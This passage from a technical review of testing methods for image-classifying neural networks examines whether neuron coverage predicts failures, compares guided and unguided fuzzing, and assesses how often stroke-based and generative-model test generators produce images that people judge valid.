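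Xie and colleagues' quantisation test shows how misleading such counts can be. They reduced some or all of each network's weights from 32 to 16 bits, ran their mutated images through the reduced copies, and counted the errors that the reduction introduced. With all weights reduced, the count ranged from 23 to 100 for LeNet-5, depending on the coverage criterion, from 435 to 1,113 for MobileNet, and from 11,793 to 58,747 for ResNet-50. With only 1% of ResNet-50's weights reduced, it ranged from 6 to 22. This jump is more likely to have a common cause, such as values too large for the 16-bit format, than to reflect tens of thousands of separate weaknesses. The cause can't be identified from the count alone, only by examining the network.

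The share of seeds that led to at least one failure is a more useful figure. With Equalized Sampling, it was 48.8% for SVHN, 83.1% for GTSRB and up to 99.4% for CIFAR-100. The GTSRB network classified 99.7% of its original test images correctly, yet the fuzzer found a failing version of most of them. This result is weaker because the fuzzer did not strictly limit the changes, so people may be unable to identify some of the altered signs.

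Counting failing seeds can also overstate the number of faults, because a network that has never seen fog may fail on thousands of seeds for that reason alone. Retraining is a rough way to check whether two groups of failures share a cause. They probably do if training on one group also corrects the other. In the FuzzInsight study, training on the failures from one criterion corrected most of those from the others. This suggests that the 1.5 million failures have far fewer causes, although the shared seeds make the test less convincing. Vekariya and colleagues leave sorting failures into faults to future work and warn that each network may have its own kinds of fault.

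### What the campaigns show about random noise

To credit a failure to noise, a tester needs a campaign with no other mutation or a record of which mutation changed the prediction. Only the TensorFuzz image experiments meet either condition:

| Campaign | Random noise among the mutations | Limit on the change | Unguided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odena and Goodfellow, quantised digits | The only mutation | 0.4 per pixel | Random search, no disagreements |
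| Xie and colleagues | One of eight | A few pixels by any amount or many by a little; one geometric change | None |
| Zhang and Sui | Half of the selection weight | Set separately for each seed | None |
| Vekariya and colleagues | Sensor noise among many changes | No strict limit | None |

The TensorFuzz quantisation result shows that random noise can bring a digit to a decision boundary while the digit stays legible. It is still consistent with the claim that independent noisy copies seldom change a prediction, because random search failed with the same number of mutations. DeepHunter's zero on ResNet-20 is also consistent with that claim, although the campaign used other transformations as well. The numerical-error experiment shows that guided noise can expose a software fault, which is different from changing a prediction.

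The large failure counts from DeepHunter and FuzzInsight, and those reported for CoDoFuzz, show that networks with good test accuracy fail under some mixture of blur, contrast, weather and geometric changes. These counts neither support nor contradict the claim about noise. Zhang and Sui's results are also inconclusive, because gradient steps could have found the violations that noise then multiplied.

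A fuzzer could easily collect the missing evidence by logging the mutation that first changed each image's prediction, the total noise in the image at that point, and the number of times it had tried each type of mutation. A tester could then divide the number of first changes caused by noise by the number of noise mutations to get a flip rate per mutation, and compare that rate with the flip formula at the same noise level.

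## Coverage studies: whether neuron coverage tracks failures

Random noise seldom crosses a decision boundary because most of its length runs parallel to the boundary. Coverage guidance could compensate if images that raise coverage also tended to lie closer to a boundary, but they don't have to, as a network with just three neurons can show.

### Coverage and prediction in a three-neuron network

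Suppose a classifier takes an image of three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and has three ReLU neurons with these activations:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(5x₃ − 1)

The score for "cat" is h₁ + 0.01h₃ and the score for "dog" is h₂. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds 0.5. The table shows a seed and three mutated copies of it:

| Image | Pixels | Activations | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Neurons covered |
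|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.70, 0 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 1, 2 |
| Copy A | 0.80, 0.70, 0.35 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.808 | 0.700 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Copy B | 0.77, 0.73, 0.20 | 0.77, 0.73, 0 | 0.770 | 0.730 | 1, 2 |
| Copy C | 0.74, 0.76, 0.20 | 0.74, 0.76, 0 | 0.740 | 0.760 | 1, 2 |

Copy A raises coverage from two neurons to three, so the fuzzer keeps it, even though "cat" now leads "dog" by slightly more. Copy C changes the prediction to "dog" with a smaller perturbation (a length of 0.085, compared with 0.15 for copy A) but covers no new neurons. The oracle would record copy C as a failure if the fuzzer happened to produce it. But coverage can't guide the fuzzer to copy C, because the fuzzer discards copy B, which is halfway there.

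A finer criterion only partly solves this. Under k-multisection coverage with sections 0.02 wide, copy B reaches new sections on neurons 1 and 2, so the fuzzer keeps it. It would also keep an image with pixels 0.83, 0.67 and 0.20, which lies the same distance from the seed in the opposite direction. Finer sections let the fuzzer accumulate more changes, but it keeps steps away from the boundary as readily as steps towards it.

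Neurons that ordinary images leave inactive might matter more in a trained network than neuron 3 does here, so the value of coverage has to be tested by experiment. The experiments address three easily confused claims: that coverage measures how varied a test set is, that it predicts how many failures the set will expose, and that coverage-guided search finds more failures than random selection in the same computing time. Adding copy A to the seed makes the test set more varied without exposing a failure, so evidence that coverage measures variety does not show that it predicts failures. Even if high-coverage sets contained more failures, a random search might find as many in the time the fuzzer spends measuring coverage.

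### Raising coverage on purpose

The most direct experiment raises coverage deliberately and measures what else changes. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, started with two standard gradient-based attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) looks for a small perturbation that changes the prediction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the perturbation that raises the network's loss most, within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. To each attack they added a regulariser that spreads activity over more neurons. For CW, the attack then minimises

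α·L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ Σₗ KL(aₗ, U)

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its largest change to any pixel, and L, weighted by α, is a loss that falls as the attack nears success. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the activations aₗ of each layer with a uniform distribution U. It is zero for a layer whose neurons are all equally active, and about 0.45 for a layer of four in which one neuron supplies 70% of the activity and the others 10% each. The weight λ, which ranged from 0 to 100,000, sets how much even activity counts relative to changing the prediction.

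They applied this to eight networks. Four classified MNIST digits and had between 478 and 35,410 neurons. Two much larger ones, ResNet-56 and DenseNet-121, classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other two predicted steering angles from road images. They produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each by varying λ, the layers the regulariser acted on and the attack settings. At a threshold of 0.2, the regulariser raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% of its original value, and the averages for individual networks ranged from 4% to 55%.

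For every suite they measured the share of images on which the attack succeeded and how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes. For the CIFAR-10 and road-image suites, they also measured how natural the images looked. Two scores from research on image generators stood in for human judgement of naturalness. The Inception Score rises when a separate network recognises each image confidently and the set contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares that network's features for the perturbed and original images, and is lower when they are more alike. The table counts the correlations between coverage and each property, over the various networks, attacks and thresholds, and treats a lower FID as favourable:

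| Effect hoped for from higher coverage | Favourable correlations | Of which strong (0.7 or more) | Unfavourable | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful attacks | 23 | 2 | 33 | 8 |
| More natural images | 20 | 1 | 44 | 0 |
| More balanced predictions | 39 | 3 | 21 | 4 |

The results for successful attacks vary too much between networks to support a dependable positive link. For ResNet-56, five of the eight correlations lay between 0.52 and 0.59, but for DenseNet-121 under CW, the correlation at a threshold of zero was −0.83. A tester could not predict whether the correlation for a new network would be positive or negative.

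Average attack success also fell steadily as the regulariser's weight, λ, grew, from 65% without the regulariser to 35% at the highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that increasing coverage is likely to harm the detection of defects. Part of the fall may simply be because the regulariser and the attack compete for the same small perturbation. Almost any second goal with a weight of 100,000 would make the attack less successful. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that their results show a lack of correlation and not causation, and they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

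The evidence on naturalness is more one-sided. FID rose with coverage in 24 of 32 cases, and none of the eight exceptions was strong. In one pair of test suites, coverage was 29% in the first and 33% in the second, but the second's FID was about 29 times as high and its images were visibly more distorted. However, more than half of the PGD naturalness results were not statistically significant, because PGD limits how much each pixel can change, which left little room for the images to differ.

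The correlations are mostly favourable, but weak. A separate experiment on digits gives better evidence of harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues first measured the coverage that each class reaches without perturbation, and found that images of "8" tend to activate the most neurons and images of "6" the fewest. They then perturbed 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network now labelled 45% of the images "8", because making an image look like an 8 to the network was an easy way to activate more neurons.

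They also checked two earlier coverage-guided tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, in case their own regulariser had caused the results. With both tools, coverage had no strong favourable correlation with attack success or naturalness. Both had turned many road scenes into completely white images while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer. No driver could choose an angle from such an image, so a wrong prediction on it is not evidence of a fault in the network.

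### Coverage as a predictor of failures

Neuron coverage and the number of failures can correlate across test sets solely because both tend to rise with the size of the set. Adding an image can't lower either. If a network misclassifies 2% of images regardless of which neurons they activate, a random set of 1,000 will contain about 20 failures and a random set of 10,000 about 200, and the larger set will also tend to have higher coverage. The same problem affects research on ordinary programs. *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes substantial confusion in that research about whether and how to control for size.

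According to *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), a 2019 study by Li, Ma and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of unaltered images with different error rates and found that existing coverage criteria did not distinguish them well. Li, Ma and colleagues suggested that the criteria may be too coarse to detect adversarial perturbations and too fine for natural errors, which are rare and scattered. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports a similar result for subsets of test data. Distance-based surprise coverage had no significant correlation with the number of faults on any dataset or network tested, and the study concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

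Corrupted images provide another check, because they cause many errors without an attacker choosing them. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, measured coverage on three versions of the same 4,370 test images of crowds. Their network, YOLOv3, draws a box around each person. Its mean average precision (mAP) rewards it for finding people and placing the boxes accurately:

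| Test images | mAP | Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Adversarial | 28.7% | 69.3% |
| Corrupted | 25.3% | 63.7% |

Coverage was highest on the adversarial images, as advocates of coverage would hope. But the corrupted images caused the largest loss of precision and had the lowest coverage of the three. A fuzzer that selects for higher coverage could therefore miss corruptions that the detector handles badly. These results come from one network, and the differences in coverage are only a few percentage points.

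Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied whether networks that reach high coverage in testing are robust. They trained 100 networks on MNIST and CIFAR images and tested them with three adversarial attacks. They measured robustness by a network's Lipschitz constant and by CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a perturbation must be to change a prediction. High coverage did not imply robustness, and networks whose coverage rose after retraining had not necessarily become more robust. The coverage criteria correlated with one another, which may explain why seven criteria gave such similar results in the FuzzInsight campaigns.

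In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) studied eight networks and three datasets. They retrained networks on test images with different levels of coverage and measured accuracy under adversarial attack. Accuracy did not rise consistently with coverage. They explain the contrast with software by what coverage records. A program that executes a new statement is doing something it had not done before in testing, but the meaning of a network's activations may lie in the whole pattern rather than in whether any single neuron is active.

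*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), a broader comparison of coverage measures, reports some positive conclusions about their usefulness. It found that structural measures, which record the network's internal activity, and non-structural ones complement each other. Neuron coverage's poor performance is not enough evidence to dismiss every coverage measure.

In the NPC study, Xie and colleagues try to follow a network's decisions more closely. For each training image, they work backwards from the predicted class's score to calculate each neuron's contribution to it. The neurons with the largest contributions in each layer form the image's critical decision path. The researchers then group similar paths within each class, and a test image adds coverage if its path, or the activations along it, differ enough from those of the group. Masking the neurons on these paths changed 98.9% of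 predictions on average, so the paths matter to the output.

Xie and colleagues report that this criterion can distinguish equal-sized test sets with different numbers of natural errors, which older criteria failed to do. This is the best evidence here that some form of coverage can predict failures, but it comes from the team that designed the criterion. A correlation across whole test sets also doesn't mean that the criterion can guide a fuzzer, which evaluates one mutated image at a time.

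### Coverage as a measure of variety

The argument that neuron coverage measures the variety of a test set began with DeepXplore. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. Images from different classes tend to activate different neurons, so a set containing every digit should normally reach higher coverage than one with only sevens.

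How well neuron coverage guides a fuzzer depends on the activation threshold. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, the unperturbed suites covered an average of 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0 but only 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75. At the lower threshold, 100 images leave a fuzzer little new coverage to find. Zhang and Sui's traffic-sign campaigns had the same problem, since every version of the fuzzer reached 100% coverage.

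Neuron coverage also ignores which combinations of neurons are active. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image with a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, so a later image of a stop sign on an empty road adds no coverage and the fuzzer would not keep it. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have over a million combinations, but a single input that activates all of them brings neuron coverage to 100%.

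Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *You Can't See the Forest for Its Trees*, proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC) to deal with these weaknesses. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion, including that it should use the exact activations instead of a threshold, take account of correlations between neurons, and need no settings chosen by the tester. NLC treats the activations of a whole layer as a distribution and measures its spread. For a layer l with m neurons,

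NLCₗ = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|

where cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) is the covariance of the activations of neurons i and j over the test set, which for i = j is the variance of a single neuron. The network's NLC is the sum over its layers. A set of near-identical images gives small variances and so a low score.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated the coverage criterion NLC by checking whether it ranked test sets in the order they had predicted. They expected 10,000 ordinary test images to score highest, followed by 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 images, then 10,000 such copies. They also expected 1,000 images, perturbed by an attack that left the predictions unchanged, to score below the 10,000 ordinary images. Only NLC scored the perturbed set lower. The other criteria scored it too high, apparently because unusual activations raised the score whether or not the prediction changed. Yuan and colleagues also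 used NLC to guide the mutation of inputs and report that it outperformed the other criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute both the NLC criterion and this evaluation in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise coverage, a competing criterion, but readers can check most of their objections with arithmetic.

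The main objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds images. Suppose two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. If two more images give +5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by updating the score only when it increases, but the result then depends on the order of the images. If the tester starts with ±10, the score stays at 100 and the later images don't count. If the tester starts with ±5, the same four images raise the score from 25 to only 62.5.

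Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to see how much the order of the images affects the score. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. A difference of a few percent between two ImageNet test sets may therefore be due only to image order.

NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't tell from a score of 5 whether testing is nearly complete or has hardly begun. Yuan and colleagues had argued that coverage of networks isn't comparable to coverage of programs, and that developers should aim for the highest score they can reach. Kim and colleagues reply that this gives no guidance on when to stop. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total for every network and dataset they tested, so the score depends little on the other layers.

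Their objection to the formula itself bears most directly on variety. NLC adds up the absolute covariances and counts each pair of neurons twice, which can reward the wrong test set. Take a layer of two neurons and two sets of four images:

| Test set | Activations of the two neurons | Combinations reached | NLC | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
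| Q | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Set Q reaches all four combinations but has half the NLC of set P, because the neurons in set P always switch together and their covariance adds to the score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume the activations occupy. The determinant ranks these two sets correctly but takes longer to compute for large layers, and Kim and colleagues concede that it would still be neither bounded nor monotonic.

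Parts of their criticism of the evaluation are less convincing. They argue that noisy copies of 100 images need not be less diverse than the full test set, and show that on CIFAR-10 the two have nearly the same average distribution of activations. But averages can match even if the images are repetitive, as they would if the set contained 100 copies of each of 100 typical photographs. They also tested both sets on 101 deliberately faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The perturbed images exposed 46 of them, which contradicts the assumption that they must be the weaker set, but this was only two more than the ordinary test images exposed.

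A fuzzer needs less from a coverage measure than a developer deciding when to stop testing does, because the fuzzer only has to choose which mutated images to keep. NLC's lack of an upper limit and its moderate dependence on order don't prevent it from guiding that choice. Kim and colleagues accept that, apart from the problem with monotonicity, NLC could still be useful for generating tests, and they call the guided-mutation experiment properly designed.

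### Guided and unguided search

An experiment can show that coverage guidance helps only if the guided and unguided fuzzers use the same mutations, seeds and computing time. In most published comparisons, they differ in at least one of these. Yan and colleagues compared coverage-guided tools with gradient-based attacks and found that the guided tools usually needed larger perturbations, often large enough for people to see. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication, confirmed that coverage guidance was less effective than gradient-based attacks. A tester who can compute gradients should therefore use them to look for adversarial perturbations. But gradients are a much stronger baseline than random selection, so these results don't show that coverage is worthless.

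Coverage-guided tools can also find failures that gradient-based attacks miss. Yan and colleagues found that retraining a network on images from a coverage-guided tool made it more robust to that tool but not to PGD, while retraining on PGD images helped against PGD but not against the coverage-guided tools. The replication likewise found that gradient-based retraining did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had exposed. Coverage-guided tools blur, rotate and recolour images, which PGD doesn't do, so these mutations may explain the extra failures better than the coverage measure does.

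The person-detection study comes closer to a fair test because it used the same mutations with and without coverage. Pavlitskaya and colleagues set aside 5,000 training images and altered them either with natural changes, such as brightness, sharpness, flipping and cropping, or with an adversarial attack that makes the detector report many people who aren't there. They counted a mutated image as a bug if the detector's precision on it was at most 60% of its precision on the original (30% in a stricter version). In the coverage-guided runs, the mutated image also had to reach higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the detector on its usual training data plus the bugs.

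The table gives the relative improvement in precision over the original detector. Each figure with coverage is an average over eight retrained detectors, and each figure without it is an average over two:

| Bugs used for retraining | Test images | With coverage | Without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
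| Natural changes | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Detectors retrained without the coverage condition did slightly better in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to show that coverage does harm. The two detectors retrained on natural changes without coverage improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on adversarial images, a gap three times as large as the difference between the averages. The detectors retrained with the coverage condition also probably saw fewer examples, because the condition can only remove bugs from the retraining set.

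Even this experiment tests only part of what a coverage-guided fuzzer does. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used coverage to decide which failures to train on, whereas AFL and DeepHunter use it to decide which passing inputs to mutate further. Choosing inputs to mutate further is the use that could lead a fuzzer to failures that single noisy copies miss. This may have happened in TensorFuzz's quantisation experiment, but the comparison there did not isolate the effect of coverage.

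Measuring coverage also takes time that an unguided fuzzer could use to test more images. If it doubles the time per image, guidance has to double the number of failures per image to find as many failures in the same time. For slow criteria such as k-multisection coverage, the gain may have to be larger.

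## Generator comparisons: realistic mutations and valid test inputs

A fuzzer can only produce images that its mutations allow, and coverage affects which of those it keeps. The fog and blur mutations in FuzzInsight leave the object in the image unchanged. Other test generators change the object itself by converting the image into a compact representation, altering that representation, and generating a new image from it.

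### Mutating a description of the image

An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values, but far fewer numbers can describe the digit's strokes. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) represents each digit as a set of curves whose shape depends on control points. In its example, a "3" has 13 control points, or 26 coordinates. Moving one point bends a stroke, which changes many neighbouring pixels together. Two or three such moves can turn a "3" into an "8" by closing its gaps. Independent pixel noise would almost never do this, because it would have to brighten the pixels in the gaps and leave the rest of the background dark.

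The flip formula shows how much more likely a random change can be to flip the prediction when a shorter description of the input limits the change to fewer directions. At a boundary distance of 0.25, pixel noise with σ = 0.05 and a length of about 1.4 flips the prediction 3 times in 10 million. If a random change of the same length can use only 26 directions, and the shortest path to the boundary lies within them, the component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of 1.4/√26, or about 0.27, instead of 0.05. The flip probability then rises to 18%.

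The gain depends on having the right directions. If the 26 directions were random, a random step would do no better than ordinary noise, although an attacker able to search them would still benefit. Stroke coordinates help because they capture how digits differ from one another and leave out nearly everything else. The 18% figure is still optimistic because, in many networks, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is a faint pattern of pixels rather than a change of shape. A stroke mutation then needs a larger change to reach the boundary, which may turn the image into a different digit.

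Photographs have no strokes to trace, so generators for them use a network trained to produce similar images. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random codes into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, often following a text prompt. In all three, a small change to the code can alter the pose, colour or style of the object.

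### Choosing where to bend a stroke

XMutant chooses its mutations using an explanation of the network's decision, in the form of a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on the prediction. One method, SmoothGrad, produces the heatmap by averaging gradients over several noisy copies of the image. XMutant groups the pixels around the control points and weights each point by the sum of the heatmap values in its group, each divided by the pixel's distance from the point. It then picks a point at random, favouring high weights, and moves it towards the part of its group with the highest heatmap values.

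Chen and colleagues compared this with the mutations of an earlier tool, DeepJanus, which moves a random control point in a random direction. Both started from the same 1,977 digits, all of which the network classified correctly. The table shows the share of digits that the network had misclassified after a given number of mutations, with SmoothGrad as the explanation:

| Mutations per digit | Explanation chooses point and direction | Explanation chooses point only | Random point and direction |
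|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 11% | 6% |
| 200 | 77% | 24% | 15% |
| 500 | 96% | 55% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 78% | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the direction, which keeps successive moves from cancelling each other out. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations work better than the simpler rule of keeping only the random moves that reduce the correct class's lead.

The digits had changed a great deal by the time random moves reached 70%, so that figure is less impressive than it looks next to the results for pixel noise. Each of the 13 control points moved about 77 times in 1,000 mutations, by a random distance of up to 1.2 each time. If the unit is a pixel, a typical point ended up about 6 pixels from where it started, in an image only 28 pixels wide.

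Ten people then looked at misclassified digits from a random sample of 200. They recognised about 90% of XMutant's images as digits and gave about 70% the original label. DeepJanus did worse on both measures, and its scores fell as the number of mutations grew. XMutant found more failures and kept the original label more often, probably because it needed fewer mutations. But the network may not have been wrong about the roughly 30% of XMutant's images that people did not give the original label.

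Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated self-steering car. The control points describe the centre line of a road, and a failure means that the car leaves the road. After 15 mutations, the best version had caused failures on 95% of the roads, compared with 65% for random mutation. This oracle doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a label. The road only has to be a valid test, so the researchers rejected roads that crossed themselves or didn't fit within a square of fixed size.

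### Comparing generative models

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models using the same search method for all three. The mutation is

z′ = z + δε

where z is the latent code, ε is independent Gaussian noise, and δ sets the size of the step. TensorFuzz adds the same kind of noise to pixels.

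The search creates a population of mutated codes, generates an image from each, and calculates the correct class's lead in probability over the most probable other class. It keeps the codes with the smallest leads, combines parts of them, and mutates the results. If the smallest lead stays the same, the search doubles δ, then resets it to its original value once the lead changes. The search keeps every number in the code within the range that occurred during the generative model's training, to avoid unrealistic images. It stops when it finds a misclassified image or reaches its iteration limit.

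The benchmark covered five classification tasks and used 364 human assessors. VAEs and GANs did well on simple datasets such as MNIST and the SVHN house numbers. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models did better, producing up to 80% more valid images that kept their label and caused a misclassification. Since the search method was the same, this is good evidence that the choice of generative model matters for detailed photographs.

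However, the generators started from different kinds of seed. The VAE encoded real test images with known labels, while the GAN started from a random code and a class label, and the diffusion model from a random code and a prompt. For the GAN and the diffusion model, the "correct" label is the class the tester requested. If the diffusion model generates a poor image of a pizza, a classifier that doesn't recognise it may not be at fault.

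Newer tools try to control the direction of the latent step. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) introduces LATTE, which encodes a seed image and an anchor image from another class. It moves the seed's code part of the way towards the anchor's, replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, and decodes it. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one test image, so a single "8" can produce tests in the direction of many different 9s, 3s and 6s.

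Duan and colleagues report that, across five datasets and ten networks, LATTE found more failures and more varied behaviour than three earlier latent-space tools given the same budget. But these failures are hard to interpret because, in tests of a single network, LATTE moves images towards other classes and counts any change from the original prediction as a failure. If it turned an "8" into a "9", a network that predicted "9" would be right, but LATTE would still count a failure. Duan and colleagues accept that a changed prediction isn't necessarily an error and call it a sign of excessive sensitivity. They also report that the images stay close to their seeds, but they measure this in a representation space, where closeness doesn't guarantee that people would still see an "8".

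A better search can sometimes raise the failure rate without making the images worse. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested two ways of restricting the latent codes of a GAN on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mixing latent codes and tuning the mixture with a binary search found more faults than random restriction and produced more varied and more valid images. The binary search may have avoided changing the images more than necessary, because it can stop close to the decision boundary.

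### How people judge generated images

Suppose a generator alters a handwritten "5" until the network predicts "6". If people still see a 5, the network has made an error. If they see a 6, the network is right and the generator's assumed label is wrong. If they see only a scribble, the image is not a valid input, and the tester can learn little from the prediction about how the network classifies digits. A generator that only checks whether the prediction has changed cannot distinguish between these cases.

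In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often test generators produce valid and invalid inputs. They count an input as valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task's domain. For an animal classifier, an unrealistic picture of a dog is still valid if people can recognise the dog, but a photograph of a car isn't.

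They ran five generators. Each produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN, all starting from the digit 5, and four of them produced 20 images for ImageNet, all starting from "pizza". Two people judged each image, out of a pool of 220 recruited online, and the researchers dropped images on which the two disagreed. The table gives the share of the remaining images that people judged valid and, in brackets, the share of valid images that kept their original label:

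| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% (92%) | 77% (79%) | 90% (94%) |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% (99%) | 96% (50%) | 100% (95%) |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100% (58%) | 90% (9%) | 60% (83%) |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99% (54%) | 81% (46%) | 100% (100%) |
| DeepJanus | Strokes | 100% (93%) | 61% (9%) | not tested |

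The digits from the two generative-model tools were nearly always valid, but people gave almost half of them a different label from the original. On SVHN, Sinvad's images usually looked like house numbers, but only about 8% were valid images that still showed a 5, so most of its apparent failures were not confirmed errors. The two pixel-based tools kept the original label far more often on MNIST. Because these tools search for changes that cause a misclassification, the results don't apply directly to random noise.

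Some of the lost labels on SVHN may be due to the photographs rather than the mutations. House-number images are small and blurred, and some include part of a neighbouring digit. DLFuzz makes only slight changes, yet people gave half of its valid SVHN images a different label. People also disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of each tool's SVHN images. Dropping the disputed images probably made the remaining set look clearer than the full one.

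The ImageNet results are much weaker evidence, because they involve one class and very few images. The two assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 images and judged six of those valid, so Sinvad's label score of 83% is based on at most six images. Testing other classes could easily change the ranking.

### Automatic validity checks

Having people inspect every image would remove much of the advantage of automatic testing. Testers can instead use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE usually reconstructs images like those in its training set well and others badly, so testers can reject any image whose reconstruction is too poor.

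Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE) to check the validity of tests from three generators, run on eight digit classifiers. They set the threshold for rejection by comparing digits with images from an unrelated dataset, such as clothing. On average, the VAE rejected 42% of the tests as invalid. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic, a tool that solves for inputs that activate chosen neurons.

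Rejected tests also matched or exceeded the coverage of accepted tests in 72% of comparisons across networks, generators and four coverage measures. In one set of DeepXplore tests, the accepted images covered 69% of a small network's neurons, and adding the rejected images raised this to 81%. A fuzzer that selects for coverage may therefore favour images unlike any the network was built to handle.

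Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, to steer the search towards failures among images the VAE could reconstruct. This produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, and reduced the average time per accepted test from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Because the same VAE was used to guide the search and to decide which tests were accepted, these large gains don't show that people would find the images more valid.

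Riccio and Tonella compared human judgements of validity with those of Dola and colleagues' validator and SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but sets its threshold from a chosen rate of false alarms. Together, the two validators agreed with people on 78% of judgements, but their errors were systematic. Among DeepXplore's digits on which both assessors agreed, Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 65, all of which people had judged valid, and accepted 28, of which people had judged 18 invalid. Many of DeepXplore's images have a background that isn't fully black, which is rare in MNIST but doesn't stop anyone from reading the digit. The 42% rejection rate may therefore greatly overstate how many tests are invalid.

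On ImageNet, both validators accepted every generated image. They agreed with people 87% of the time on average only because people also judged most of the images valid. The VAE had learned such a wide range of colours and textures that it could reconstruct even meaningless patchworks of them.

Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label. Both accepted at least 97% of Sinvad's house-number images, although most no longer showed a 5. An automatic validator can remove some unusable images, but a person still has to identify the digit.

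### More failures or more certain labels

Small changes to an input usually keep its label but seldom cause a failure. Making the changes larger causes more failures but also leaves more doubt about whether the label is still correct. A tester can accept more doubt if people will check the results.

Suppose two generators each produce 10,000 images. The first changes the model's prediction on ten images, and the original label is still correct for all ten. The second changes the prediction on 4,000 images, and the original label is still correct for 9% of them, the same rate as for Sinvad on SVHN. The second generator finds 360 real errors, but people must look at about 11 images to find each one. It is the better tool for finding faults if people do this checking, but without it the measured failure rate is 40%, even though only 3.6% of the generated images are known to be errors.

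The 6,000 images on which the prediction stayed the same may also include errors. If a mutation turns a "3" into an "8" and the network still predicts "3", the oracle records a pass. A generator that often changes the correct label can thus produce a low failure rate because the network's prediction stays the same when it should change. Checking only the reported failures would miss these errors, so a tester who wants an error rate also needs people to label a random sample of the passes.

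Low levels of pixel noise largely avoid these problems because they rarely change what people see. The few failures they find are usually easy to accept as errors. Stroke and latent-code mutations find failures that noise would almost never find, but they require more labelling work from the tester.

### Changing questions to language models

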